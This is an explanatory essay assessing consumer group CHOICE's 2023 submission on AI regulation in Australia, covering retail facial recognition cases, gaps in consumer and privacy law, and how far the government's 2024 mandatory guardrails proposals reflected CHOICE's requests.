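# CHOICE's submission to Australia's 2023 Safe and Responsible AI consultation

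## What did the government ask in 2023, and what protection did consumers already have?

In August 2023 the Australian consumer group CHOICE advised the federal government on regulating artificial intelligence (AI) in a submission titled *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. It made eight recommendations, including an economy-wide AI law and a specialist regulator to enforce it. The government proposed binding rules for high-risk AI in 2024 and dropped them in 2025, so what happened to the submission is a fair test of how much influence a consumer group has in a debate that industry also joined.

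### The discussion paper

CHOICE's submission responded to a discussion paper, also called *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources issued on 1 June 2023. Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, launched the paper in *Safe and responsible AI*, alongside a National Science and Technology Council report on generative AI. He said Australia already had some safeguards and should now consider whether they were fit for purpose.

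*Mind the Gap* (2023), a guide to the department's paper by the law firm Cornwalls, explains that the paper defined AI broadly, as any product or service using AI techniques, from simple rule-based algorithms to neural networks. It adds that the paper also covered automated decision-making that may involve no AI. A lender's scoring formula was therefore in scope, along with ChatGPT. "Governance" included voluntary schemes as well as regulation. The department excluded AI's effects on jobs, national security and intellectual property, as well as purely military uses.

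Much of the paper surveyed the Australian laws that already affected AI, what other countries were doing, and the measures a government could take. *An AI balancing act* (Mellis and Thomas, 2023), a two-part guide from the law firm MinterEllison, lists more than a dozen of these measures, from public education and industry codes to legislation with penalties and outright bans. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources placed them on a scale from voluntary to regulatory. Its public notice of the consultation, *Responsible AI Australia have your say* (2023), invited views on voluntary approaches, enforceable ones, or both.

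The department also attached a draft risk management approach, under which an organisation's duties would increase with the harm its system could do. *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, a summary by another law firm, King & Wood Mallesons, describes its three levels.

| Level | Impact | Duties on the organisation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor; limited, reversible or brief | Basic self-assessment, general explanation, user training | Spam filters, chatbots that direct customers to services |
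| Medium | High; ongoing and difficult to reverse | Detailed self-assessment, plain-language notices, further risk management | Preliminary credit checks on business loans, chatbots for emergency services |
| High | Very high; systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Impact assessment with outside peer review, published explanations, further risk management | Surgical robots, self-driving cars |

Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023) adds personalised shopping recommendations to the low-risk examples, and Mellis and Thomas add hiring software to the medium-risk ones. So most of the AI that ordinary customers meet would have fallen into the two lower levels, where businesses assess themselves. The European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, was stricter on recruitment, which it listed as high-risk, according to the Australian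 Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). The EU also proposed to ban some uses, such as government social scoring, because they posed an "unacceptable risk". The employment-law alliance Ius Laboris pointed out that the Australian draft had no such class.

The paper's 20 questions, which Cornwalls reproduces in full, included some about bans. In question 10, the department asked whether any high-risk applications should be banned completely, and by what criteria. In question 12, it asked how bans on activities such as social scoring, or facial recognition in certain circumstances, would affect the technology sector and trade. In question 20, it asked whether a risk-based approach should be voluntary or mandatory, whether it should cover public bodies, private ones or both, and whether the duties should fall on developers, deployers (the organisations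 that use a system) or both. The choice between voluntary and mandatory mattered because a lender told to assess its own software would be legally required to do so only under a mandatory scheme.

Like CHOICE, the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch distrusted voluntary measures. In *Submission* (Floreani, 2023), it opposed voluntary codes in general and supported a risk-based approach, but doubted that the department's version was sophisticated enough to work. It also wanted a ban on "one-to-many" facial recognition, which compares a face with a database of faces.

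The Department of Industry, Science and Resources extended the consultation's closing date from 26 July to 4 August. It counted over 500 submissions, more than a fifth of them from individuals, as well as 345 people at virtual town halls and over 200 at roundtables. Many others were asking for similar things at the same time as CHOICE, so any claim about its influence has to take them into account.

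### CHOICE and facial recognition in shops

CHOICE, whose legal name is the Australian Consumers' Association, is an independent, not-for-profit organisation funded by its members. Australians know it best for its product tests, but it also does journalism and advocacy. It had recently carried out its own AI investigation when it responded to the consultation.

In April 2022 CHOICE began asking 25 leading retailers whether they used facial recognition, and read their privacy policies. That June, *Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys using facial recognition technology in stores* (Blakkarly, 2022) reported that the three chains appeared to be capturing customers' "faceprints", the unique facial features that software can use to recognise a person. CHOICE could identify only retailers that answered the question or disclosed the practice in a policy, so the true number may have been higher. According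 to CHOICE, more than three in four Australians did not know that businesses were using facial recognition.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which enforces the Privacy Act, opened investigations into Bunnings and Kmart in July 2022. Its announcement, which CHOICE added to its article, acknowledged that the investigations followed CHOICE's report. Both chains paused their use of the technology the same month (CHOICE, 2022).

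The legal outcome has been mixed. In 2024, Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind ruled against the hardware chain Bunnings, which had compared the faces of people entering its stores with a database of individuals it considered high-risk (Gilbert + Tobin, *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology*). The case covered 62 stores over a period between 2018 and 2021. The Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the central part of the ruling on 4 February 2026 (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026, *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*). It held that Bunnings could rely on an exemption from the duty to obtain consent for the limited purpose of fighting retail crime and protecting staff and customers from violence. According to the OAIC, the tribunal still agreed with Kind that Bunnings had failed to notify customers properly and should have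 carried out a formal, documented risk assessment.

Kind did not appeal. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, Kind told retailers to treat the decision as a case study, not as permission to use facial recognition. That reading is sound, because the tribunal relied on facts that few shops share: the size and layout of the stores, a serious problem with repeat offenders, and the sale of axes and drills. LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful* also warns against treating the decision as an endorsement of the technology.

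Bright Law's *Privacy and facial recognition technology* describes a Kmart system that captured the face of everyone who entered any of 28 stores or went to the returns desk between 2020 and 2022, to catch refund fraud. Kind found in August 2025 that this was neither necessary nor proportionate. According to SBS News' *Unlawful*, Kind's reasons included the system's limited effectiveness and the value of the fraudulent returns compared with Kmart's profits. Kmart has taken the matter to the tribunal, with hearings due in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* (2026). In the same notice, the OAIC announces guidance that follows the Bunnings decision, and it still asks retailers to assess each use case by case.

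### The law as it stood in 2023

No Australian statute in 2023 dealt specifically with AI. Mellis and Thomas divide the laws that applied to it into general ones, such as the Privacy Act 1988 and the Australian Consumer Law (ACL), and laws for particular sectors, such as the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989, which covers software that works as a medical device. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, the submission of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023) stress that Australian law is generally technology-neutral, so a business that misleads a customer by algorithm has the same obligations as one that does so by letter. But they found gaps in the law, and thought government and industry had relied too long on self-regulation to cover them.

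The ACL is the national law on misleading conduct, unfair contract terms, consumer guarantees and product safety. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces it, along with competition law. In the discussion paper, the department relied on the consumer guarantees, which are assurances about quality and fitness that the law attaches to a sale. The Consumer Policy Research Centre's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), a consumer think tank's submission, shows that these guarantees were weak. A business that broke a guarantee faced no civil penalty, while one that misled a customer could face a penalty of millions of dollars. If a regulator went to court over a broken guarantee, the judge could only order the business to give the customer the remedy it already owed. The guarantees also contained no specific obligations for software in a product or for software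 updates.

Some harmful conduct was legal in 2023. The Consumer Policy Research Centre gave the hypothetical example of a supermarket that sets each shopper's prices from their browsing and from data it buys about their behaviour elsewhere online, so that people on very low incomes pay more for essentials. This practice is usually called surveillance pricing. The centre considered it legal at the time and thought a well-drafted ban on unfair trading could prevent it. The Australian Consumer Law had no such ban, and it had no general duty to supply only safe products.

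The Privacy Act governed the personal information used by AI systems, mainly through notice and consent. A business could bury its request for consent in long terms and conditions, collect the data, and use it in almost any way. The Consumer Policy Research Centre gave the example of renters, who have little choice about which agent's application software they use and cannot easily object if it scores them. Its 2023 national survey found that half of Australians did not know where to seek help if a company misused their data. Electricity and telephone customers could complain to an ombudsman, but there was no ombudsman for digital services.

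Finance had a stronger regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which could temporarily ban a financial or credit product that had caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm to consumers. CHOICE cited this "product intervention power" as a model for AI. It also urged ASIC and the ACCC to use their existing powers, since some of the harms from AI already involved breaches of laws they enforced.

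The only guidance specific to AI was the government's eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles, published in November 2019 to guide the design, development and use of AI systems. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources tested them with large companies such as the Commonwealth Bank, Microsoft and Telstra, and was proud that Australia had adopted them early. Davis and colleagues judged that ethical guidance of this kind had done little to change how organisations behave.

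### Rules before sale and remedies after harm

The dispute over the submission depends on the difference between ex-ante and ex-post regulation. Ex-ante regulation applies before a product goes on sale and requires a business to take steps such as testing a system, assessing its risks or obtaining approval. Ex-post regulation provides remedies after harm. If a customer or regulator shows that the business broke the law, a refund, compensation or a penalty follows.

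Under an ex-ante rule, a lender that uses software to decide on loans would have to check it for bias before the first customer applied. If the law offers only remedies, a rejected applicant must find out that software made the decision, suspect that the decision was wrong and complain to the right body. The Consumer Policy Research Centre thought this unrealistic, because people often cannot know that incomplete data or a bad assumption lay behind the result. Some harms are also hard to undo. In January 2024, the Australian Government accepted that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI before it occurred.

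Ex-ante rules also have drawbacks. Mellis and Thomas note that legislation is less flexible than other measures, may add to the regulatory burden, and could stifle innovation or keep overseas advances in AI out of Australia. Regulators must also guess which uses will prove dangerous, and if they guess wrong, they either burden a harmless product or allow a harmful one.

Some existing law already applied before harm occurred. ASIC could act on a likely harm, and the tribunal's decision on Bunnings shows that the Privacy Act already required a retailer to assess the risks before switching on its cameras. But nobody checked whether Bunnings had done so. The system was running by 2018, CHOICE exposed it in 2022, and the tribunal ruled in 2026. The duty gave shoppers little protection while enforcement depended on an outsider noticing the breach. CHOICE's *Op ed* (2023), which promoted the submission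 and listed facial recognition first among the risks, called for a firmer rule that would make businesses guarantee an AI system is safe and fair before they release it.

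## What did CHOICE ask for, and do its arguments hold?

CHOICE's submission made eight requests of the federal government:

1. Pass an economy-wide AI law.
2. Build it on a risk-based framework, with restrictions and prohibitions on high-risk uses.
3. Require AI systems to be safe, fair, reliable, transparent and accountable.
4. Define AI in the law, in terms that will still fit when the technology changes.
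5. Strengthen existing laws by adding a general safety provision and an unfair trading prohibition to the ACL and modernising the Privacy Act.
6. Establish an AI Commissioner with civil and criminal penalty powers.
7. Give the Commissioner power to restrict or suspend AI products that cause "significant consumer detriment".
8. Create a digital ombudsman to decide complaints about harm online, including harm from AI.

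Request 5 would amend laws that already apply to AI, so the government could grant it without passing an AI law at all.

CHOICE defines some of the five requirements in request 3 more precisely than others. "Reliable" means that developers and operators regularly check a system's accuracy. "Transparent" means that consumers know when and how a business is using AI on them, and can give or withdraw consent. "Accountable" means human oversight and personal responsibility for high-risk systems, with compensation for people harmed by those systems. "Safe" means only that a system should be safe for consumers to use.

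### Changes to existing law

A general safety provision would require businesses to supply only safe products, whether or not a specific standard exists. In 2023 the ACL relied on mandatory standards, which a minister had to make product by product. The Consumer Policy Research Centre used button batteries to show how slow this could be. The first Australian campaign about their danger to young children began in 2012, but the mandatory standards took effect only in 2022.

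CHOICE called the provision a "pre-market control" on unsafe AI. That slightly overstates it, since no regulator would inspect a chatbot before its launch. The business would have to satisfy itself that the product was safe, and would be liable if that judgment was wrong. Product safety law also deals mainly with physical injury, so the provision would work better against a dangerous AI toy than a biased loan model.

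An unfair trading prohibition would cover conduct that exploits customers without being misleading or unconscionable, the two main tests the ACL already applied. CHOICE wanted a general principle and bans on specific practices. It thought a well-designed prohibition would stop businesses using AI to trick people into bad decisions and would also cover biased algorithms. The Consumer Policy Research Centre pointed to the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI under a ban on unfair and deceptive practices that dates from the 1930s. This example supports request 5, but it also shows that a regulator can investigate an AI company without an AI law.

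On privacy, CHOICE asked the government to adopt the recommendations that the Attorney-General's Department made in its review of the Privacy Act. One was a "fair and reasonable" test, which CHOICE took to mean that businesses could use data only for its intended purpose and keep it only as long as necessary. Another would make businesses explain what information they use in automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

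### The Commissioner and the ombudsman

CHOICE's proposed AI Commissioner would enforce the new law, possibly from inside the ACCC. It could demand information, investigate systemic problems, issue warnings and infringement notices, and seek penalties. Davis and colleagues at the Human Technology Institute also proposed an "AI Commissioner", but theirs would only give advice and guidance. The shared title makes support for CHOICE's version look wider than it was, because the Consumer Policy Research Centre was referring to the institute's version when it saw value in an AI Commissioner.

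A business operating a high-risk system would have to give the Commissioner an impact assessment setting out the system's risks and what the business had done to reduce them. Details would go on a public register. If the register had existed in 2022 and covered facial recognition, CHOICE could have looked up which shops used the technology instead of questioning 25 retailers.

CHOICE did not say whether a business must file its assessment before launch or, more importantly, who would check it. Weatherall, Cellard and colleagues (2023) observe in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* that the organisation best placed to judge a system's risk may have reasons to understate it. They suggest publishing some assessments, as CHOICE's register would, or giving each type of system a default risk level and making the business prove that its own system is safer.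 The Consumer Policy Research Centre wanted a regulator to confirm businesses' self-assessments.

The intervention power would let the Commissioner suspend an AI product because it was likely to cause harm, as ASIC can with a credit product. The Consumer Policy Research Centre argued that a similar power over data practices would have let the privacy regulator restrict some uses of facial recognition in shops as soon as it began investigating. Instead, shoppers had to rely on the retailers' good faith.

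The digital ombudsman, an idea CHOICE took from the ACCC, would help people who cannot tell which law a business has broken. A customer harmed by an algorithm may have a privacy, discrimination or consumer complaint. The ombudsman would decide the complaint or send it to the right body.

### The argument for a separate law

CHOICE argued that businesses cannot be trusted to regulate themselves, that sector-specific laws leave gaps, and that AI causes distinctive harms. It concluded that Australia needed a general AI law in addition to its existing laws.

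Against self-regulation, CHOICE cited reports that Uber knew its Australian launch was illegal and that Meta had lost a European court case over its use of data. Both involve binding law, so they are better evidence of bad faith than of the failure of voluntary codes. Reset.Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023) has more direct evidence. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, initially rejected the safety codes the online industry had drafted for itself as too weak, then accepted six and permanently rejected two. Only eight platforms, not including Telegram, had signed the voluntary code on misinformation. These examples concern online platforms, whereas the companies CHOICE had caught using facial recognition were ordinary retailers. Still, the examples are good reasons to doubt that AI companies would write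 strict rules for themselves.

CHOICE warned that businesses could exploit gaps by designing their practices to fall outside a sector's rules. It was concerned about health and financial technology but gave no example of a company doing this. Weatherall and colleagues gave a more specific example of a gap. They thought the consumer guarantees in the Australian Consumer Law probably covered a company that sells an AI app but not the developer of the underlying model, who may be the only one able to fix its faults.

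The Consumer Policy Research Centre accepted that there were gaps but wanted economy-wide consumer and privacy reform first, with some AI-specific rules, such as mandatory labelling, in addition. It cited as a warning the Consumer Data Right, a scheme that lets people share their banking and other data with new providers. The scheme has its own privacy rules, but customers lose those rights once their data leaves it. A special law for AI could similarly leave people poorly protected outside its scope if the general law stayed weak.

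CHOICE asserted that AI's harms were unique and increasingly complex, but said little about why. Weatherall and colleagues give some reasons: AI can do harm faster and on a larger scale than was possible before, and its workings are often opaque and its errors hard to predict. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023), in *Safe and Responsible AI*, agreed about speed and scale but thought most of the risks were the same as in any human decision-making system. It gave the example of Robodebt, the government scheme that unlawfully raised debts against welfare recipients. Robodebt was automated but used no AI, so a law aimed only at AI might not have covered it.

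CHOICE's case is weakest on the need for a separate AI law. The failure of self-regulation and the gaps between sectors justify binding rules that apply to everyone, but a stronger Australian Consumer Law and Privacy Act could provide many of them. To justify a separate law, CHOICE also had to argue that AI is different, and it left most of that argument to others.

### The survey

CHOICE also cited its Consumer Pulse survey of 1,087 Australian households, conducted from 7 to 22 June 2023 with quotas for age, gender and location. The survey found that 71% of consumers were concerned about the use of their data in automated decision-making, and that over half were concerned about its use to personalise the products and services marketed to them.

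A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so if the quotas produced a representative group, the survey is large enough to show that concern was widespread. But CHOICE's submission does not give the question's wording, and people can worry about their data without wanting an AI law or a new regulator. The survey also did not measure how many people AI had harmed. Davis and colleagues cite a more relevant study by the University of Queensland and KPMG, which found that only 35% of Australians thought current safeguards were adequate and that respondents preferred government regulation to industry self-regulation.

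### An algorithm that charges older shoppers more

CHOICE's op-ed gave higher prices for older people as an example of the harm automated pricing can do. For instance, an online retailer might use an algorithm to set each customer's price for a kettle. If its data showed that older customers rarely compared prices, the algorithm could charge them more for the same kettle.

CHOICE had already investigated a similar case in early 2020, when it had 60 people sign up to the dating app Tinder and record the price of its premium service. CHOICE's *Tinder charges older people more* reports that the monthly price ranged from $6.99 to $34.37, and that people over 30 were on average quoted more than double the price for younger users. CHOICE's *New research finds Tinder Plus price discrimination is a worldwide issue* reports that Consumers International and the Mozilla Foundation later found that older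 users paid more in five of six other countries.

The kettle retailer may well have been breaking the law in 2023. The Age Discrimination Act 2004 prohibits treating a customer less favourably because of age, or because of a characteristic that people of that age generally have, even if this is only one of the reasons. So using shopping habits instead of birth dates would not necessarily protect the retailer. The Act also prohibits unreasonable practices that disadvantage an age group, and the business must prove that the practice is reasonable. The law firm Armstrong Legal says the rules for goods and services cover the terms on which a business provides them, which would naturally include the price. The Act has exemptions, but Paul Harpur, a discrimination law expert whom CHOICE consulted, thought Tinder's pricing was unlawful.

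The ACL was less helpful. *Tinder's discriminatory pricing practices and misuse of data* (2020), CHOICE's complaint to the ACCC, alleged that Tinder had misled customers by not telling them that it used their data to set prices, and that its contract terms were unfair. CHOICE admitted that the ACL might not be suited to such problems, and that a law against unfair practices might work better. A retailer could also avoid the first allegation by disclosing the practice, and still charge older people more.

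The kettle buyer's main obstacle is practical, because each customer sees only one price and has no reason to suspect that others see a lower one. CHOICE needed 60 mystery shoppers to reveal Tinder's pricing pattern.

CHOICE's scheme would help most if the law classed pricing algorithms as high-risk. The retailer would have to tell customers that an algorithm was setting their price, and send the Commissioner an impact assessment, which should show the effect on older people. The Commissioner could suspend the system while it investigated, and customers could complain to the ombudsman. But CHOICE did not say how it would classify pricing, and the department's draft put a related use, shopping recommendations, at the lowest risk level. CHOICE said certain low-risk uses would be subject only to existing laws. If pricing were one of them, customers would depend on the Age Discrimination Act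 and the reforms in request 5.

The unfair trading prohibition would matter more if the algorithm overcharged poorer customers instead of older ones, because discrimination law does not protect people from being treated worse because they are poor, as Weatherall and colleagues note. The Consumer Policy Research Centre's supermarket example is such a case, and the law in 2023 did have a gap there.

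### What CHOICE left unclear

CHOICE asked for prohibitions but didn't list any uses that Australia should ban. Its only example was the EU's proposed ban on "subliminal techniques" that cause physical or psychological harm. CHOICE said only that facial recognition might need extra legislation, although it had played a leading role in exposing the technology's use in Australian shops. Electronic Frontiers Australia was more specific, naming four practices from the EU's draft: subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and most live biometric identification by police in public places. CHOICE produced its own list in 2024.

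CHOICE also blurred the difference between high-risk and prohibited uses by asking for "legal restrictions and prohibitions on high-risk uses". In the EU, a business may sell a high-risk system if it meets certain duties, but may not sell one that poses an unacceptable risk. A company that makes hiring software, for example, needs to know whether its product would be regulated or banned.

The "fair" requirement has a similar problem. CHOICE defined it as "fair and free from unlawful discrimination", but discrimination was already unlawful, and CHOICE had said the new rights should not replicate other laws. The word "fair" could add protection for groups such as people on low incomes, or a duty to test for bias before launch, but CHOICE did not say which it meant.

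CHOICE discussed harms such as discrimination, scams, misinformation and dangerous advice from chatbots, but not catastrophic risks. This was a reasonable limit for a consumer group. Floreani, writing for Digital Rights Watch, went further and described existential threats as a distraction from harms already happening. But Gradient Institute's *Submission response to AI regulation discussion paper* (2023) criticised the department for ignoring the public safety risks of the most capable models. CHOICE's test of "significant consumer detriment" would be an awkward basis for controlling such a model before it was sold to consumers.

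### The case against

The Business Council of Australia (2023) made the fullest case against a single law in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. It argued that existing laws already applied to AI because they regulate harm whatever technology causes it, and that businesses mainly lacked guidance on how to apply them. It said an AI Act would overlap with those laws and catch harmless uses, and pointed out that the department's draft would require training for people who play chess against a computer. It also said the EU's privacy law had reduced innovation and jobs, especially in smaller firms, for little lasting benefit. According to InnovationAus' *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act*, the Tech Council of Australia feared that new AI-specific rules and tighter copyright law would drive investment overseas. It also opposed a single regulator, preferring a body of experts to advise existing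 regulators.

CHOICE answered the charge of duplication by arguing that the AI law would cover only what other laws missed, and that one set of rules would be more consistent than many. These arguments are only partly convincing, because the kettle retailer could still face the AI Commissioner, the ACCC, the privacy regulator and a discrimination complaint over one algorithm. CHOICE suggested that the Commissioner could coordinate a forum of the existing regulators, which might reduce the overlap but would not remove it.

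On cost, CHOICE claimed in its op-ed that regulation would encourage innovation, but gave no evidence. Reset.Tech Australia made the case properly. It argued that with clear rules, companies know what they may do and the public has the confidence to use AI. It added that self-regulation also has costs, because companies must draft the codes. Neither side had direct evidence about AI laws, since the EU had not yet finished its own. The Business Council relied largely on studies of a privacy law, and Reset.Tech Australia on a British research institute's analysis.

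CHOICE did not answer two of the Business Council's more practical objections. The Council said people may ignore notices about AI as they ignore cookie banners, which would weaken the transparency requirement. The Consumer Policy Research Centre partly agreed, saying notices are useful only where customers have a real choice. The Council also said a business needs data about disability to check whether its system disadvantages disabled people, but privacy law discourages it from holding that data. CHOICE asked for both fairer systems and stricter privacy without discussing this conflict.

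The dispute was not simply between business and everyone else. The Law Council of Australia, in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, wanted stronger and more precautionary regulation but opposed a comprehensive AI Act. Electronic Frontiers Australia wanted bans and binding rules but thought AI-specific legislation was probably unnecessary. Davis and colleagues supported an AI Act, but only as a framework for other reforms. On the business side, the consulting firm EY, in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), recommended a national risk-based framework and an agency able to issue binding rules, which was close to CHOICE's position.

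The law firm HSF Kramer (2023) found general support for a risk-based approach in the submissions it sampled, so that part of CHOICE's plan was fairly uncontroversial. The disagreement was over a single law, a single regulator and bans. According to HSF Kramer, the software company Atlassian favoured a mixture of binding and voluntary rules in 2023. National Australia Bank would accept targeted AI regulation where existing law left a material risk uncovered. *Time-Consuming and Costly* (Swan, 2024), an article in The Sydney Morning Herald, named Atlassian and the four big banks as opponents of a standalone AI Act, but it described their response to the 2024 proposals, not to the 2023 consultation.

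### The EU and Canadian models

CHOICE cited the EU's AI Act and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as models, and warned that Australia risked falling behind. The EU passed its law, and Swan reports that the final version bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, as well as systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, disability or socioeconomic situation. But its duties for high-risk systems, the part closest to CHOICE's impact assessments, do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all unfinished government bills.

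## Did the submission shape the mandatory guardrails?

The Australian Government issued its interim response to the consultation on 17 January 2024, about five months after CHOICE made its submission. It accepted that existing law did not deal adequately with the risks of AI, particularly in high-risk uses and the most advanced models. It promised to consider mandatory safeguards for organisations that develop or deploy AI in "legitimate, high-risk settings". King & Wood Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* (2024) treats this as a decision to regulate. That slightly overstates the response, because the government still had to decide whether mandatory safeguards were appropriate and, if so, whether to put them in existing laws or a new Act. The law firm also noted that the government had not decided whether to ban any uses.

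The government wanted low-risk AI to continue "largely unimpeded" under existing law, although submissions had identified at least ten areas of law that might need updating. Its immediate measures were a voluntary AI Safety Standard, work on voluntary labelling of AI-generated material, and a temporary group of expert advisers.

CHOICE at first welcomed the commitment on guardrails and asked again for a well-funded AI Commissioner, in *Australians to get ‘guardrails’ for safe AI use*. By March it was more critical. In *Australians want AI regulation, but the government is falling short* (2024), its consumer data advocate Kate Bower called the plan "bare minimum protection" because it left low- and medium-risk uses to existing law. CHOICE had accepted in 2023 that existing law was enough for certain low-risk uses, so the disagreement was over the uses between those and the high-risk ones.

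Bower relied on a new survey of 1,058 households, which CHOICE conducted online from 16 January to 5 February 2024, with quotas for age, gender and location. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed businesses should have to ensure an AI system is fair and safe before releasing it, and 77% agreed the government should require businesses to assess the risks first. 69% wanted an independent third party to assess those risks.

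Respondents to these agree-or-disagree questions didn't have to choose between a safer product and a cheaper or earlier one, and few people would say that a business should be free to release unsafe AI. The 69% figure is the most informative, because it concerns a specific measure that the government had left open. But none of the published questions were about an AI Act, a Commissioner or the interim response.

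### The September 2024 proposals

On 5 September 2024, Husic and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources launched a second consultation. The department's *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) set out who would have new duties, what the duties would be, and what kind of law could impose them.

To decide whether a use was high-risk, an organisation would consider the possible harm to:

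- people's human rights;
- their physical or mental health and safety;
- their legal position, or something similarly significant;
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law.

It would then consider how severe and widespread the harm could be. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would be high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not. This was stricter than the department's 2023 draft, which had classed hiring software as medium-risk.

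The principles would not have settled every consumer case. The first principle might apply to a retailer that charges older people more for a kettle, since Australian human rights law covers age discrimination, but the retailer could argue that a few dollars is not a severe harm. The retailer would also make the initial assessment itself, which leaves the conflict of interest that Weatherall and colleagues had warned about.

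The department treated general-purpose AI separately. These models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks, so nobody can foresee all their uses. The department proposed applying the guardrails to all of them, but asked whether to cover only the riskier ones instead, selected, for example, by the amount of computation involved. Developers of the largest models with potentially dangerous capabilities would have to tell the government when they trained them. An advocacy group's page on the consultation, *Mandatory Guardrails*, described the paper as much more mature than its predecessor and noted that it acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm.

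The department offered three ways to make the guardrails law:

1. **Domain-specific reform.** Amend existing laws one by one, and let existing regulators enforce them.
2. **A framework law.** Define high-risk AI and the guardrails in one statute, which would take effect only where other laws were amended to refer to it. Existing regulators would still do the enforcing.
3. **An AI Act.** Create duties that are enforceable in their own right, under an independent AI regulator. This could be a new body or an existing one with wider powers.

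Most existing laws apply to the business using hiring software. Under the first two options, the software's maker might not be covered by the guardrails at all if no existing law applied to it. The third option would cover the maker directly, and would exempt sectors whose own laws were already strict enough, such as medical devices.

### CHOICE's reply

CHOICE responded on 4 October 2024 with *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings*, which supported the principles, the ten guardrails and the third option, an AI Act. CHOICE argued that reforming one sector at a time would be slow and inconsistent, because regulators have different priorities and new kinds of business may not fit clearly into any sector. It thought a framework law suits cases where existing laws need tidying, whereas AI needs new rules and new methods of enforcement. It compared an AI Act with the separate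 statutes Australia already has for medicines, aviation, insurance and gene technology.

CHOICE also named the practices it wanted to ban, which it had not done in 2023:

- facial recognition technology;
- social scoring to deny services to consumers or discriminate against them;
- intentionally manipulative AI, particularly when aimed at vulnerable people.

The first is far too broad as written, because it would cover unlocking a phone with one's face, which the department had given as an example of a use that isn't necessarily high-risk. CHOICE presumably meant the kind of surveillance it had found in shops, but the wording of a ban has to specify that. The other two are narrower and resemble practices that the EU had already prohibited.

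CHOICE also wanted companies to have clearer responsibility at the top, so that nobody could use a system's autonomy as a defence, and explicit guidance on when to suspend or shut down a system. It repeated its requests for privacy and consumer law reform and a digital ombudsman, but did not mention the product intervention power, one of its more original proposals in 2023. Guidance to companies on suspending their own products is much weaker than a regulator's power to suspend them.

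Industry again opposed a separate Act. Swan named Atlassian and the four big banks among the opponents. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had already conceded that an AI Act could duplicate other laws, complicate relations between regulators, and take time and money to set up. It also acknowledged that record-keeping could be a major burden, especially for smaller businesses. It proposed careful drafting and exemptions, which would reduce the duplication but require agencies to agree on where each law stopped applying.

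### How closely the guardrails matched CHOICE's requests

The government's proposals overlap a good deal with CHOICE's requests. Whether CHOICE influenced them also depends on whether others asked for the same things, whether the government credited CHOICE, and what the government left out.

| Guardrail | What the organisation would do | Closest request from CHOICE in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish its governance policies and who is responsible | Accountable systems |
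| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Impact assessments |
| 3. Data governance | Check the quality, origin and security of data | Privacy reform, in part |
| 4. Testing | Test before launch and monitor afterwards | Reliable systems |
| 5. Human oversight | Ensure people can understand the system and intervene | Accountable systems |
| 6. Informing users | Disclose AI decisions, interactions and content | Transparent systems |
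| 7. Challenges | Let affected people complain or contest a decision | Digital ombudsman, in part |
| 8. Supply chain | Share information between developers and deployers | None |
| 9. Records | Keep documents that regulators can inspect | Commissioner's power to demand information |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show before launch that it meets the guardrails | Impact assessments |

The guardrails match the submission less closely in their details. CHOICE wanted customers to be able to give or withdraw consent, but the sixth guardrail would only require that they be informed. CHOICE also wanted personal responsibility for high-risk systems, while the department made the organisation responsible for the guardrails. The seventh guardrail would create a complaints process inside the business that caused the problem, which is useful but does not replace an outside ombudsman. The tenth might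 let a developer carry out its own conformity assessment, although the department also considered outside assessors.

Some of the measures found in both CHOICE's submission and the guardrails also predate the submission. The department's June 2023 draft already included impact assessments, explanations for the public and training for users. CHOICE supported making such duties compulsory.

### Who else wanted the same thing

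Many others supported the broader parts of CHOICE's position. The Australian Government found a consensus in the 2023 submissions for a risk-based approach, and broad agreement that voluntary commitments were not enough for AI that could cause harm. It reported that consumers and academic groups were more likely than industry to want new laws or an AI Act. Others had also suggested bans on behavioural manipulation, social scoring and large-scale real-time facial recognition. The government had therefore heard much the same ideas from others before CHOICE's October 2024 list.

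The department modelled the guardrails mainly on the EU's AI Act and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. It credited both in the proposals paper and traced several guardrails to particular provisions. For instance, the first follows the Canadian requirement for an accountability framework, and the ninth follows the EU's rules on records. CHOICE had recommended the same two laws as models, so the simplest explanation for the resemblance between its submission and the guardrails is that both drew on those laws.

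CHOICE's support could still have made a difference, because ministers may be more willing to propose binding rules when a well-known consumer group backs them. But so many submissions agreed on the main points that the guardrails would probably have looked much the same without CHOICE's.

### Did the government credit CHOICE?

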